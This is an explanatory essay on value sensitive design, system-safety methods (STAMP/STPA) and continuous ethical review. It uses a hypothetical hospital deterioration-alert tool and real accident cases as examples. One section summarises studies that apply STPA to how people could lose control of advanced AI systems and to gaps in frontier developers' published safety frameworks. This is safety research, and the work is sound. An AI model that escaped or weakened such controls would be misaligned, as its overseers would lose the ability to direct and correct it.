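IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European farming-technology project, points out that the layers cannot be deduced from one another. The idea of fairness does not set the limit at two percentage points rather than one or five, so someone has to choose the figure and defend it.

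The limit is also useful only if there are enough patients to show whether the tool meets it. Suppose the company tests the tool on the records of 2,000 women and 2,000 men who deteriorated, and it misses 300 of the women (15%) and 200 of the men (10%). With groups this large, chance could plausibly shift the measured difference by about two points either way, so the five-point gap is almost certainly real. A small hospital with 100 deteriorating patients of each sex would have a margin of error of about nine points, so it could not tell whether the tool met the requirement even if its staff recorded every case perfectly.

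### When requirements conflict

The company can easily pass both tests by raising the threshold for men until the tool misses 280 of them, or 14%. The difference between the sexes falls to one point, and nurses receive fewer false warnings. But care gets worse, because the tool now misses 80 more men and finds no additional women.

To rule this out, the company adds a requirement that the tool miss no more than 12% of either group. To meet it, the company has to lower the threshold for women. Suppose this reduces the number of women missed from 300 to 240 but raises false warnings from four to six per nurse per shift. The tool now meets the fairness requirement but no longer meets the one that protects nurses' concentration.

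Van de Poel describes four strategies for such conflicts:

- *Optimising* means putting both values on one scale. Managers would have to say how many false warnings they would accept in order to find one more deteriorating patient.
- *Satisficing* means setting a minimum for each value and accepting any design that meets them all. No current design does, so the company would have to loosen one of the limits.
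- *Respecifying* means finding another requirement that still respects the value. The company could limit interruptions rather than false warnings, and send less urgent warnings to a screen at the nurses' station.
- *Innovating* means looking for a new design that avoids the conflict. If the model also read each patient's breathing rate, for example, it might recognise more women without raising more false alarms.

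The last two are worth trying first because they may avoid sacrificing either value. But nurses might overlook the screen, and breathing rate might add little. If both options fail, the company would have to decide how much concentration to give up for how much fairness.

### Systems that learn

Umbrello and Van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, argue that designers cannot assume a learning system will keep the values they built into it. The system may adapt in ways that "disembody" those values, and people may be unable to see from the model that this has happened.

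A hypothetical tax department trains a neural network to pick out returns for closer inspection. To avoid bias, the designers remove ethnicity from the data, and then postcodes, which can serve as a substitute for ethnicity. They also check that the training examples are representative and do not repeat the prejudices of past inspectors. The network may still learn what amounts to a biased rule for selecting people, one that nobody wrote and that is hard to find by inspecting the network. The designers can reduce this danger by training the network to be fair as well as to find fraud, but they cannot rule it out in advance.

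Umbrello and Van de Poel extend value sensitive design to the whole life of an AI system. Their process has four phases, in which designers analyse the context, identify values, formulate requirements and test prototypes. The last phase continues after release. If monitoring reveals an unwanted effect, or a value that nobody had considered, the designers change the system and go through the phases again.

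They also separate values that designers should promote as far as possible from values that designers must respect as limits. For the alert tool, finding deteriorating patients early would be a goal, and the cap on differences between women and men would be a limit. This distinction rules out some trade-offs between values but doesn't settle how strict the limit should be.

Umbrello and Van de Poel use seven factors from *How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) for the norms in the middle of the hierarchy. The paper supports its analysis with 27 projects. One factor is that designers should state requirements that tests can prove wrong and then introduce the system in small steps.

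Umbrello and Van de Poel illustrate their method with Corona Datenspende, a German app through which volunteers shared health data from phones and smartwatches to help track COVID-19. They applied the method after the app's release, so the example shows how someone might use the method but not whether it improves a product. The example also points to a kind of effect that requirements alone are likely to miss. Dutch scientists had warned that tracing apps might give people a false sense of security and make them less careful about keeping their distance. Umbrello and Van de Poel doubt that anyone can reliably predict such behaviour without trying an app on people, and they recommend trials of increasing size, as with new drugs. Nurses might similarly check on patients less often because the alert tool is silent.

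### Fitting ethics into agile development

Much of this advice suits a *waterfall* project, in which a team settles the requirements, then designs, writes and tests the software in order. Many teams now use *agile* methods instead, building software in short cycles, often called sprints, and choosing tasks for each one from a list called the backlog. A long ethics report written at the start of an agile project can easily be out of date by the tenth sprint.

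*EKIP* (Raper and Coeckelbergh, 2022) describes an Austrian project to add ethical requirements to the methods that developers already use. In its example, an analyst tells a patient about a planned tool that predicts diabetes from diet and lifestyle. The patient replies that she eats well on some days and badly on others, depending on how busy she is. Her reply becomes a requirement that the tool cope with variable diets, and the developers decide how to meet it. Raper and Coeckelbergh suggest that a team may need a psychologist or social scientist to run such conversations. They explain the reasons for the project and its general approach, but leave the details of how to gather the requirements to further work.

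*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed scheme, SAFE-AI, for small and medium-sized companies that make medical AI and have no ethics staff. The team writes each ethical concern on a card and puts it in the backlog with an owner, a time estimate and conditions for completion. For a card on gender bias, for example, the team checks the balance of women and men in the training data, then compares the model's errors and the resulting patient outcomes for the two groups. Company leaders then decide whether the model is good enough to release. The team reviews it against the same measures whenever anyone retrains or adjusts it.

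This puts ethical work where programmers will see it, and an unfinished card is harder to forget than a paragraph in a policy. But the conditions on the card have to be the right ones. For clinical tools, Nemteanu and colleagues give the example of at least 95% accuracy overall and a difference of no more than 5% between groups. If only 2% of the alert tool's patients deteriorate, a tool that never sends a warning is 98% accurate and may be almost equally accurate for every group. Teams using SAFE-AI are also supposed to compare missed cases and false alarms between groups, and if they did so properly, they would notice that the tool had missed every patient who deteriorated.

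Nemteanu and colleagues estimate that the framework adds about an hour of planning per sprint and up to six hours of ethical work. They developed it over 20 weeks with a small medical-AI company, with advice from clinicians and regulatory specialists, but nobody has yet tried it on a live project. They plan to use it on two of the company's products and record the hours spent, the number of fairness measures defined and staff opinions. Those results could show whether the framework is practical, but not whether patients receive fairer treatment.

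### Sharing authority with affected people

In all these schemes, the company is free to ignore what patients say. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, want to give affected communities a share of decision-making power. They divide the lifecycle into five phases: co-framing, co-design, co-implementation, co-deployment and co-maintenance. Citizens help to define the problem, choose data sources, review error reports and test the system before release. After release, a standing committee of citizens can recommend changing the system or shutting it down. The lifecycle also gives communities veto rights.

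Involving people during co-framing could change the alert tool more than any later adjustment. Relatives may notice a change before the tool detects it, and they might ask for a simple way to call for help, alongside the model or instead of it. A company that asks relatives only about the colour of the warning screen will not learn about this request.

Mushkani and colleagues based the lifecycle on a literature review and four three-hour workshops in Montréal in 2024. The twenty participants were nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates. No lay citizens took part, so professionals developed a plan to share power with the public. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the lifecycle as a concept that still needs practical evaluation. They have not tested whether it reduces harm, what it costs, or what happens when a community's veto conflicts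 with an organisation's own duties.

One workshop participant said that monthly meetings would last only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Without this support, the people who attend are likely to be those with free time and money.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that any group of participants can speak for everyone a system affects. Raper and Coeckelbergh object that interviews will never capture every value, and that without strict oversight the results could amount to a set of prejudices. Friedman and colleagues' method partly addresses this objection because it has teams look for indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the system but will never use it. Designers can also start from a published list of values. Umbrello and Van de Poel recommend combining a list with interviews, because a list may omit something important in a particular setting, and interviewees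 may not mention a common danger of AI. Using both catches more than either alone, but the values of a group that nobody thought to invite may also be missing from the list.

Even when all stakeholders are included, they don't have equal influence. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect those of marginalised people or future generations. A technique called *value dams and flows* gives minorities some protection, because designers usually include a feature that most people want but avoid one that even some people strongly oppose. A few patients could then stop the company from selling their records, but a few managers could also block a feature that shows how often their ward ignores warnings. Someone still has to judge whether an objection is a moral one.

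Another worry is that requirements fix a system's values before anyone knows how people will use it. Van de Poel accepts that some consequences become clear only in use. Google Glass, spectacles with a camera, made people nearby feel that their privacy was under threat even when the wearer was not recording. Designers who had considered only data privacy would have missed this. Society's priorities can also change, as they did when sustainability became more important in the late twentieth century. Advocates reply that they always meant teams to repeat the work, but Van de Poel finds that in practice most attention has gone to the early stages, such as identifying values, and less to operating and maintaining the technology.

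In *A robot with human values*, Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues studied how value sensitive design was applied to a robot for the food and farming sector. The method gave technical researchers a broader view of non-technical requirements, but without a rule for trade-offs, it was unclear how they should deal with conflicting values.

Such a rule would have to settle cases like one invented by Nemteanu and colleagues, in which an AI tool changes the order in which hospital emergency staff see less urgent patients. Longer waits harm about nine people a year, nearly all of them older patients, while better use of staff prevents about 25 other cases of harm. Someone who counts only the total would keep the tool, but someone who thinks older people should not be harmed to make other patients safer might reject it.

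Van de Poel answers that design for values should not commit to a single moral theory, because it has to work among people who disagree about morality. People sometimes agree on a requirement for different reasons. A hospital lawyer may want a limit on differences between women and men because she fears a lawsuit, and a nurse may want it because she thinks it is just. This is a good reason not to build one formula into the method. But without a formula, a team that has to choose this week gets less help, and the person with the most authority may simply decide. If the team records its choice in writing, others can at least challenge it.

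There is also little evidence on how well these methods work. Van de Poel knows of few good examples in which a team addressed several values throughout a design and someone then systematically evaluated the result. He also finds no good method for checking whether a finished design embodies the intended values. The company can measure whether the alert tool misses women and men at similar rates, but it cannot learn from that measurement whether fairness requires equal miss rates. Van de Poel prefers the term "design for privacy" to "privacy by design" because no design will ever resolve every privacy problem.

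## The system-safety view of design and operation

A system can harm people even when every part of it meets its requirements. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an accident at an English chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into its condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the software should sound an alarm and leave its settings alone. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when the catalyst was already in the reactor but the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated, and a relief valve released the reactor's contents into the air.

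The sensor, the software and the valves all worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have helped. The plant needed a rule that water must flow whenever catalyst enters the reactor, which means the software must always open the water valve first. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to fault trees with a box marked "Software Fails", because software involved in accidents has usually done what its programmers intended.

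Ethical requirements can have the same weakness. The alert tool could miss cases at equal rates in women and men and send few false warnings, yet patients could still go unattended because the hospital has assigned too many beds to one nurse.

### Safety as a problem of control

System-safety engineers regard safety as a property of the whole system of people, software and institutions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench but cannot call the valve safe without knowing which plant it will be used in. Similarly, the same alert tool, equally accurate in both places, may be safe in a hospital with a doctor on every ward at night and unsafe in one where a single doctor covers six wards.

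Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), attributes accidents to inadequate control, meaning that people or machines have failed to enforce the *constraints*, or limits on behaviour, that keep the system safe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies her work to AI, extends control well beyond operating a machine to include physical design, company rules, regulation and a culture in which staff report problems.

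The model has two hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it. Each runs from lawmakers through regulators and managers down to the people and machines that do the work. Rules and resources pass down, and reports pass up. To connect the two hierarchies, the manufacturer must tell its customers what it assumed about the conditions of use, and the customers must tell the manufacturer how the system performs. On this view, the feedback gap is a fault in the safety controls, as serious as a missing alarm.

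### The four conditions for control

Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby. They apply to any *controller*, whether a thermostat, a nurse or a ministry:

- *Goal:* the controller must have an aim or a limit to maintain. The nurse's aim is that deteriorating patients get treatment in time.
- *Action:* it must be able to affect what it controls. She can examine a patient or call a doctor.
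- *Observability:* it must be able to find out what state things are in. She has the patient, the chart and the tool's warnings.
- *Model:* it must have a model of how the process behaves. She knows how sepsis usually develops. Because she also relies on automation, she needs a second model, of what the tool can and cannot detect.

Observability can fail while the display looks normal. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move and saw a signal that seemed to confirm it had moved, but the signal showed only that the valve had power. The alert tool would have the same flaw if it marked a warning as "delivered" once the phone network accepted it, whether or not a nurse had seen it.

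Leveson argues that software which only gives advice can still be critical to safety, although companies sometimes claim it isn't because a person makes the decision. Advice controls the process indirectly. For example, a nurse with fourteen patients will probably go first to the one the software names on her phone. The software therefore needs an accurate model of the process too.

Dobbe uses the four conditions to examine the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk classification system. The system could affect families' lives, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family, and lacked safeguards. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The four conditions explain well how officials could go on doing such damage, but less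 well why the government adopted such a harsh policy, which Dobbe also treats as part of the cause. A better model of the families would have helped only if officials had wanted to avoid harming them.

### Three versions of the same system

Controllers can be confident in a wrong model. In a diagram adapted from Leveson, Dobbe separates the designer's mental model, the operator's mental model and the actual system.

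The company's engineers picture the alert tool as it was during testing, when readings arrived on time and a nurse answered each warning. The nurses base their picture on a short training session and months of experience. They have learned that the tool is wrong about dialysis patients, and they may have come to believe that no alerts means patients are fine. The ward now has older patients, a new laboratory machine and a nurse who enters her readings in a batch after each round. The engineers stopped observing wards when testing ended, the nurses see only their own ward, and nobody announces when conditions there change. Both pictures therefore differ more and more from each other and from the actual ward, even if everyone is competent.

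In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, wanted to steer towards a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart labelled it R, so they typed R into the flight computer. The computer used R for another beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, including the crew's failure to check the entry, the mismatch between chart and computer, poor training and the lack of an international standard. Each would fully explain the wrong turn. If investigators stop at "pilot error", the mismatch remains and could mislead another crew.

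In *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, Leveson describes a real hospital case. A nurse did not give a patient a medicine before surgery, and the patient suffered harm. She had never given it in similar cases, and nothing had gone wrong. This was a new type of operation that required the medicine, but nobody had told her. The doctor was also confused about who was responsible for giving it, and the electronic record did not specify. Everyone thought somebody else was doing it. The omission happened three times before investigators examined the whole system and found these causes.

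Operators also depart from procedure on purpose, often for good reasons. Suppose the hospital requires a nurse to go to the bedside after every warning, which takes ten minutes. Six false warnings would take up an hour of her twelve-hour shift, and her other patients would get less attention. She therefore examines each dialysis patient once on return and dismisses the warnings that follow. Rasmussen and other researchers distinguish the *normative* procedure, which designers or managers write down, from the *effective* procedure, which people actually use to get the work done. Studies have found such departures even in nuclear power plants, where they looked rational given the operators' workload and time pressure. Workers who want to pressure managers without striking can follow every rule, which may bring work close to chaos.

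If staff depart from written rules every day, an investigator can nearly always find someone who broke one before an accident. Leveson is therefore not surprised that investigations attribute 70 to 80% of accidents to operator error.

Some departures are careless, though. A nurse who silences her phone because she is tired produces the same log entries as one who silences it because she has just examined the patient, so someone has to ask the nurse why she did it. Dobbe recommends that designers, operators and affected people periodically compare their mental models and correct them. For example, an engineer from the company could spend a night shift on the ward twice a year.

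### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. A test driver was in the car to take over in dangerous conditions. Dobbe recounts that most journalists focused on the driver after evidence emerged that she had been looking at her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, identified the driver's role as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and a lack of adequate ways to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The board attributed Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture.

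The driver had a goal and could brake, but she had to keep watching the road while the car drove itself. The vigilance studies Bainbridge cited give good reason to expect attention to fail in a job like that. Uber was also a controller, and its drivers were part of the system it controlled. Because its oversight was ineffective, it was poorly placed to notice that a driver had stopped watching. In its model of the test, the company assumed an attentive driver, and its managers had too little feedback to correct that assumption.

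Dobbe doubts that stricter procedures and design checklists would be enough, and prefers to change the conditions in which people work. He cites three of Leveson's design principles: operators should have more than one way to keep the system safe, have enough time and feedback to act in steps, and be able to notice and reverse an error before it does harm. In a test car, this could mean independent automatic braking, an earlier warning of obstacles, and a camera that sounds an alarm when the driver looks away.

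He also describes a fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway. Tesla stated that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the trailer against a bright sky. The NTSB acknowledged errors by both drivers, but found that the car's design let its driver disengage for long periods and that the system could not identify a crossing truck. Dobbe chose these cases to illustrate his argument, so they are weak evidence of how common such causes are.

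A company could misuse this reasoning to excuse itself by blaming "the system". Leveson's reason for not assigning blame is practical, since investigators who look for a culprit tend to stop when they find one. The NTSB, however, criticised both the driver and her employer. Dobbe recommends what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls a "just culture", in which an organisation settles in advance how it will judge risky acts, who will take part and how people can appeal.

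### Migration towards higher risk

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk. People keep looking for ways to save money and effort, and each saving may seem reasonable to the person making it. Together, the savings use up the margin of safety until an ordinary slip is enough to cause an accident. Rasmussen considered this migration predictable, and therefore manageable, because people adapt in a consistent direction.

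Leveson applies his argument to the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Under pressure to cut costs, managers had stopped refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. A worker then left out a safety disc while washing pipes. Leveson thinks something else would have triggered an accident if the worker had inserted the disc. A similar leak had done less harm the year before. In *Safety-III*, she finds the same pressure in outpatient surgery in the United States, where hospitals perform increasingly complex operations and staff often waive safety checks that slow them down.

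On the alert tool's ward, nurses might begin to check patients every two hours instead of every hour because the tool monitors them. The manager sees that nothing has gone wrong and leaves a post vacant. Then the IT staff raise the alert threshold because the remaining nurses complain about false warnings. Each decision relies on a safeguard that another decision has weakened, and nobody can see all three.

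People often cannot tell where the limit of safe behaviour lies until they have crossed it. Even then, they may not have an accident, and they may take their luck as evidence of safety. This uncertainty also makes Rasmussen's claim hard to test. After an accident, an investigator can usually find a history of small cutbacks, but well-run hospitals have such histories too. The claim becomes more useful when a team chooses measures in advance, such as the share of warnings that nurses answer within fifteen minutes, and decides how large a fall would require action. Leveson points out that aviation has driven its accident rate very low while continuing to meet its commercial goals, so migration toward the limit is not inevitable.

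### STPA applied to the alert tool

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards before they cause an accident. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into five steps: defining the purpose, modeling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, finding out why they might occur, and deriving safety requirements.

To define the purpose, the team first names the *losses* it wants to prevent. Those affected decide what counts as a loss, so the list can include unfair treatment as well as injury. Here it has two entries:

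- L1: a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment came too late.
- L2: one group of patients receives worse protection than others.

The team then names the hazards that could lead to these losses. A hazard must be a state of the whole system, so "the model scores a patient too low" doesn't qualify, although it may be a cause of one. The team chooses two:

- H1: a patient is deteriorating and nobody who could treat the patient knows (L1).
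- H2: the tool has become unreliable for some patients and nobody who could correct it knows (L1, L2).

Next the team draws the control structure, usually as a diagram with arrows for actions and feedback. In table form, it looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's engineers | The tool | Define deterioration, retrain the model, release updates | Test results, patient outcomes, number of dismissed warnings |
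| Hospital managers and IT staff | Work on the ward | Set the threshold, write the response rule, assign nurses | Response rates, complaints |
| Alert tool | The nurse's attention | Send or withhold a warning | Pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results |
| Nurse | The patient's care | Go to the bedside, call a doctor, dismiss a warning | The patient, the chart, the warnings |

The engineers receive the number of dismissals without the reasons, so they have no way to notice H2 in its early stages.

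The team now takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "go to the bedside", these are:

- *Not done:* the nurse stays away while the patient deteriorates.
- *Done when it causes a hazard:* she leaves a patient who is struggling to breathe to answer a false warning.
- *Done too early, too late or in the wrong order:* she arrives two hours after the warning.
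- *Stopped too soon or continued too long:* she takes one normal blood-pressure reading and leaves, though the patient needed watching.

Suppose the team examines one case of an action not done, in which the nurse dismisses a warning about a patient who has just returned from dialysis and is developing sepsis. The four conditions for control help the team find out why a conscientious nurse might do this. Her goal may be unclear, because the response rule requires her to answer every warning promptly but doesn't cover two arriving together. She may be unable to act because the only other nurse is on a break. She may be unable to observe the danger because this warning looks the same as the false ones. Her model may also be wrong, because almost every earlier warning about a dialysis patient was false. The tool's model is wrong too, because it has no information about dialysis.

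When it turns to remedies, the team should try to eliminate a hazard before settling for making it rarer or limiting the harm. Leveson's example is hospital tubing. Connectors that fit only the right tube prevent a mix-up, while a policy on connecting tubes correctly only makes one less likely. For the alert tool, the team writes four requirements:

1. The tool must take recent dialysis into account when it interprets a patient's blood pressure.
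2. Each warning must show the readings that raised the score.
3. If a patient's readings worsen after a nurse dismisses a warning, the tool must send another one to a second nurse.
4. Nurses must be able to record why they dismissed a warning with one tap. The hospital must send these reasons and the patients' outcomes to the company every week, and a named engineer must reply within thirty days with a change or an explanation.

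The last requirement gives the designers feedback. For example, the ward might receive 200 warnings in a month, of which the nurses dismiss 120. If the nurses give no reasons, the company sees only a 40% response rate. Recording the reasons lets the engineers learn that 80 of the dismissals concerned dialysis patients, two of whom were deteriorating. The nurses' shortcut was sensible, since it was right 78 times out of 80, but it was dangerous for those two patients. The engineers can see that they should neither switch off warnings after dialysis nor leave the tool as it is.

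Dobbe distinguishes this feedback from the kind a controller uses from minute to minute. The nurse needs a blood-pressure reading tonight, while the engineers need to see a pattern over weeks to reconsider the design. A system can supply one well but not the other. The new channel must itself also satisfy the four conditions. If the named engineer has no authority to change the tool, the weekly file improves only observability.

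### Applications to AI since 2025

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the worry that people may lose the ability to direct advanced AI systems. For each element of a simple control loop, including the controller, its model of the process, its sensors and the delays between them, the paper identifies features of AI that could make that element fail. It turns these into prompts for people responsible for an AI system and demonstrates them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

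Barrett and colleagues limit their work to one simple type of control system in operation. It does not yet fully cover groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or controllers that combine people and AI. A nurse using the alert tool arguably belongs to that last category, so the gap matters for ordinary products too. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether the framework would apply to AI far more capable than today's.

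In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to study how a frontier AI company might govern its own use of the technology. They modelled a generic developer from public documents. They found that published safety frameworks leave some governance responsibilities and feedback channels unspecified, but they stress that companies may have such arrangements without publishing them. The finding therefore concerns what outsiders can check, which still matters if regulators or the public are to rely on the frameworks.

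Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA to reinforcement learning and tried it on a simulated delivery drone in a forest. The neural network that flew the drone had no separate parts to place in a control diagram, so they divided the mission into phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and tested how the drone behaved when conditions changed.

With one tree in its path, the drone succeeded on every flight in still air and in a light breeze of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees, the rate was 90% even in still air. The flight paths showed that the drone sometimes passed closer than the permitted 25 centimetres to a single tree in still air, a hazard not visible in the 100% success rate because these flights still counted as successful.

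Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres per second if other conditions closely match its training. But the drone broke their own distance limit even in still air, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The still-air tests also consisted of only 20 flights, and a drone that fails on average one flight in seven would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing all 20 without failure. The researchers used their findings to revise the training, adding stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left the results of the retraining to future work, so it is unknown whether these changes made the drone safer.

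### Disputes about the method

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts applying STPA to the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. In the alert tool's case, a team that drew its boundary around the ward would not have written the requirement for feedback to the company. Older methods depend on judgement too, as the very different estimates of the space shuttle's risk showed, and STPA at least records its judgements so that others can challenge them. However, this helps only if someone does challenge them. Two teams could analyse the tool separately and then merge their lists, though this would double the cost.

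STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson considers this a small loss because the accuracy of such figures for complex systems is disputed. Carlucci and colleagues explain that, for loss of control over frontier AI, there is no agreed way to break the danger into steps and no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate. But managers need figures where they exist. STPA does not rank the hospital's four requirements, so if the hospital can afford only one this year, a count of dismissed warnings and missed patients would help it choose. Managers can combine the methods, using STPA to find dangers and ordinary risk analysis to compare those that staff can count.

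It is harder to tell whether STPA finds more real hazards in AI systems than other methods do. Senczyszyn and colleagues claim that their version can reveal dangers that standard evaluations miss, but they did not have a second team examine the same drone with another method, and an ordinary robustness test would also have varied the wind. Leveson cites aviation's safety record and promising early work in hospitals, but aviation changed in many other ways over the same decades, and she developed the method she recommends. A fairer test would have one team use STPA and another use failure mode and effects analysis on the same hospital tool before release, then compare their lists of hazards with what went wrong in the first year.

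In *STPD*, Harel (2026) argues that STPA assumes engineers can identify most hazards while designing a system. This assumption is weak when AI components and their surroundings keep changing, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, which Leveson co-wrote, concedes that analysts usually cannot predict every sequence of events in a complex system, but argues that they can still prevent whole classes of accident. For instance, sending a second warning when a patient's readings worsen works regardless of why the nurse dismissed the first.

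This answers the objection about numbers better than the one about change, because an update could make the second warning unreliable, or the hospital could stop sending its weekly file. Harel would have the running system continuously check that its design assumptions still hold, and move to a safe state when they do not. He accepts that this would make the analysis much more complex. On the ward, many of those assumptions concern people, such as that a second nurse is on duty to receive the warning, and software can check them only if the hospital keeps its records up to date.

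## Ethical assessment repeated throughout a system's life

Software can check only some of the assumptions that a system's safety depends on, so people have to recheck the rest. Proponents of continuous ethical assessment want them to do this regularly for as long as the system runs.

*Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) provides early evidence that teams were not repeating their ethical assessments. The researchers interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between February and April 2021. They called the usual practice "done-once-and-forget" because teams assessed ethical risks at one step of development and did not return to them. One interviewee recalled a long, thorough privacy assessment that led the project to add privacy controls. Lu and colleagues still count it as an example of the problem because the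 system could change afterwards. Another interviewee doubted that anyone could ever complete an assessment of a system that changes over time. A third said "we shouldn't really care about" whether a system still works in ten years.

This finding predates the EU AI Act and can't show how companies work today. Everyone interviewed belonged to one organisation, and most worked on research models rather than finished products. Lu and colleagues also didn't count how many projects had only one risk assessment. But the interviews showed a strong wish to keep checking systems after release, and little guidance on how to do it. One interviewee wanted a tool that would warn a team when measurements were approaching the limits but still within them.

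Some of the same researchers then looked for practices that teams could reuse. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) draws on 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other organisations. It lists each practice's benefits, drawbacks and known uses. A known use shows that somebody has adopted a practice, which is weaker evidence than a measured reduction in harm.

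### Triggers, reviewers, records and duties to act

Anyone who plans repeated assessment has to decide what triggers a review, who carries it out, what they record and who must act on the result. For the alert tool, the company and the hospital might agree on this plan:

| Trigger | Who reviews | What they record | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months have passed | A senior nurse and a hospital data analyst | Missed patients and false warnings, for women and men separately | The ward manager |
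| The company has a new version of the model | The company's test team | Old and new scores for the same patients | The head of product, who can block the release |
| The hospital changes its equipment or staffing | The hospital's IT staff and a ward nurse | What changed, and how warnings and responses changed afterwards | The hospital's medical director |
| A patient suffers harm, or nearly does, while the tool is silent | A doctor from another ward and a company engineer | What the tool and the nurse each knew, hour by hour | The medical director, who can switch the tool off |
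| Three relatives or nurses make the same complaint | A patient representative and a company designer | The complaint, and the reply to it | The company's product team |

The plan needs both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by events. Only a scheduled review is likely to reveal a gradual change, such as a ward's patients becoming older, but a death needs attention before the next scheduled date.

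Simple arithmetic can help in choosing how often to review a system. In the earlier example, the errors that got past the nurses rose from 10 to 60 a month. Suppose the rise happens suddenly, at a random time. Reviewers checking once a year would find it after six months on average, after 300 extra errors. If they checked every three months, they would find it after six weeks on average, after 75 extra errors. Checking twice as often as that would prevent only about 37 more. The calculation assumes that reviewers notice the rise and that somebody corrects it at once. If the correction takes a year, more frequent reviews will make little difference.

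### The Socio-Technical Feedback loop

A nurse can change how she works tonight, but a change in the law may take years. In 2024 a team at the Dutch research organisation TNO proposed a method that allows for these different speeds. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio‑Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life‑Cycles*, divide the work into four connected loops:

- *Governance* is the slowest. Lawmakers, regulators and military authorities set the laws and principles that a system must respect, and revise them in the light of experience.
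- In the *design* loop, a mixed group of specialists and users decides what the people and the AI system should each do. They turn values into requirements, for which value sensitive design is one suitable method.
- In the *development* loop, engineers build the system, and others train its users and prepare the organisation around it. They then test the people and the technology together.
- *Operation* is the fastest. Users adjust the system for a particular mission, decide whether to use it at all, and review what it does before, during and after use.

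Each slower loop sets limits for the faster ones and receives feedback from them. Heijnen and colleagues say that governance already has methods such as committees and debates, but that these are often used only once. They also warn engineers against settling moral questions that the design left open. An engineer who finds a requirement technically impossible should report the conflict, because quietly choosing a substitute would change the design without consulting the people responsible for it.

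The team illustrates the loops with an invented military base in a city. Terrorists have been driving cars full of explosives at its gate, so the commander installs rapid-fire guns that a guard can activate remotely. The guns may hit bystanders, and the guard may mistake an ordinary car for an attacker's. Before anyone uses the guns, a legal review leads to requirements for the guard's controls and for what the guns do when something fails. Trainers then prepare the guards. Once the guns are in use, staff monitor incidents and use what they learn to improve the training or the design, and sometimes to reconsider the ethical guidelines.

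The example shows why the speed of each loop matters. Heijnen and colleagues class a means of control as "immediate" if it takes effect within ten seconds, "medium" if it takes up to a day, and "long" if it takes more than a day. Most of the methods they list are long. A guard has only a few seconds to stop a speeding car, so other people must have exercised most of the control earlier, by choosing the target zone, the training and the rules for firing. A review that examines only the guard's decision will miss those choices.

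The same loops would apply to the alert tool's trouble with dialysis patients. Starting tonight, a nurse can examine each patient who returns from dialysis. Within months, engineers could add dialysis records to the model. The design team might reconsider whether a blood-pressure reading should trigger a warning by itself. Over several years, the hospital could change its purchasing rules to require every supplier to answer reports from nurses.

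Heijnen and colleagues explain these connections more clearly than what should trigger them. They give no general rule for how many incidents should reopen the design, and they let each project team assign responsibility according to the methods it chooses. This flexibility makes the method usable for very different weapons, but it also allows a busy team to postpone the decision. They were still testing the method on realistic cases when they published it, so their chapter supports its reasoning more than its effectiveness.

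### Ethics-based auditing at AstraZeneca

An organisation can also ask an auditor to check whether its conduct matches its stated principles, which Mökander and Floridi call *ethics-based auditing*. The auditor takes the principles as given. A *functionality audit* examines the reasons behind a system's decisions, a *code audit* examines its software, and an *impact audit* examines the effects of its outputs. For the alert tool, an impact audit would compare outcomes for women and men on the ward, which the auditor could do without understanding the model.

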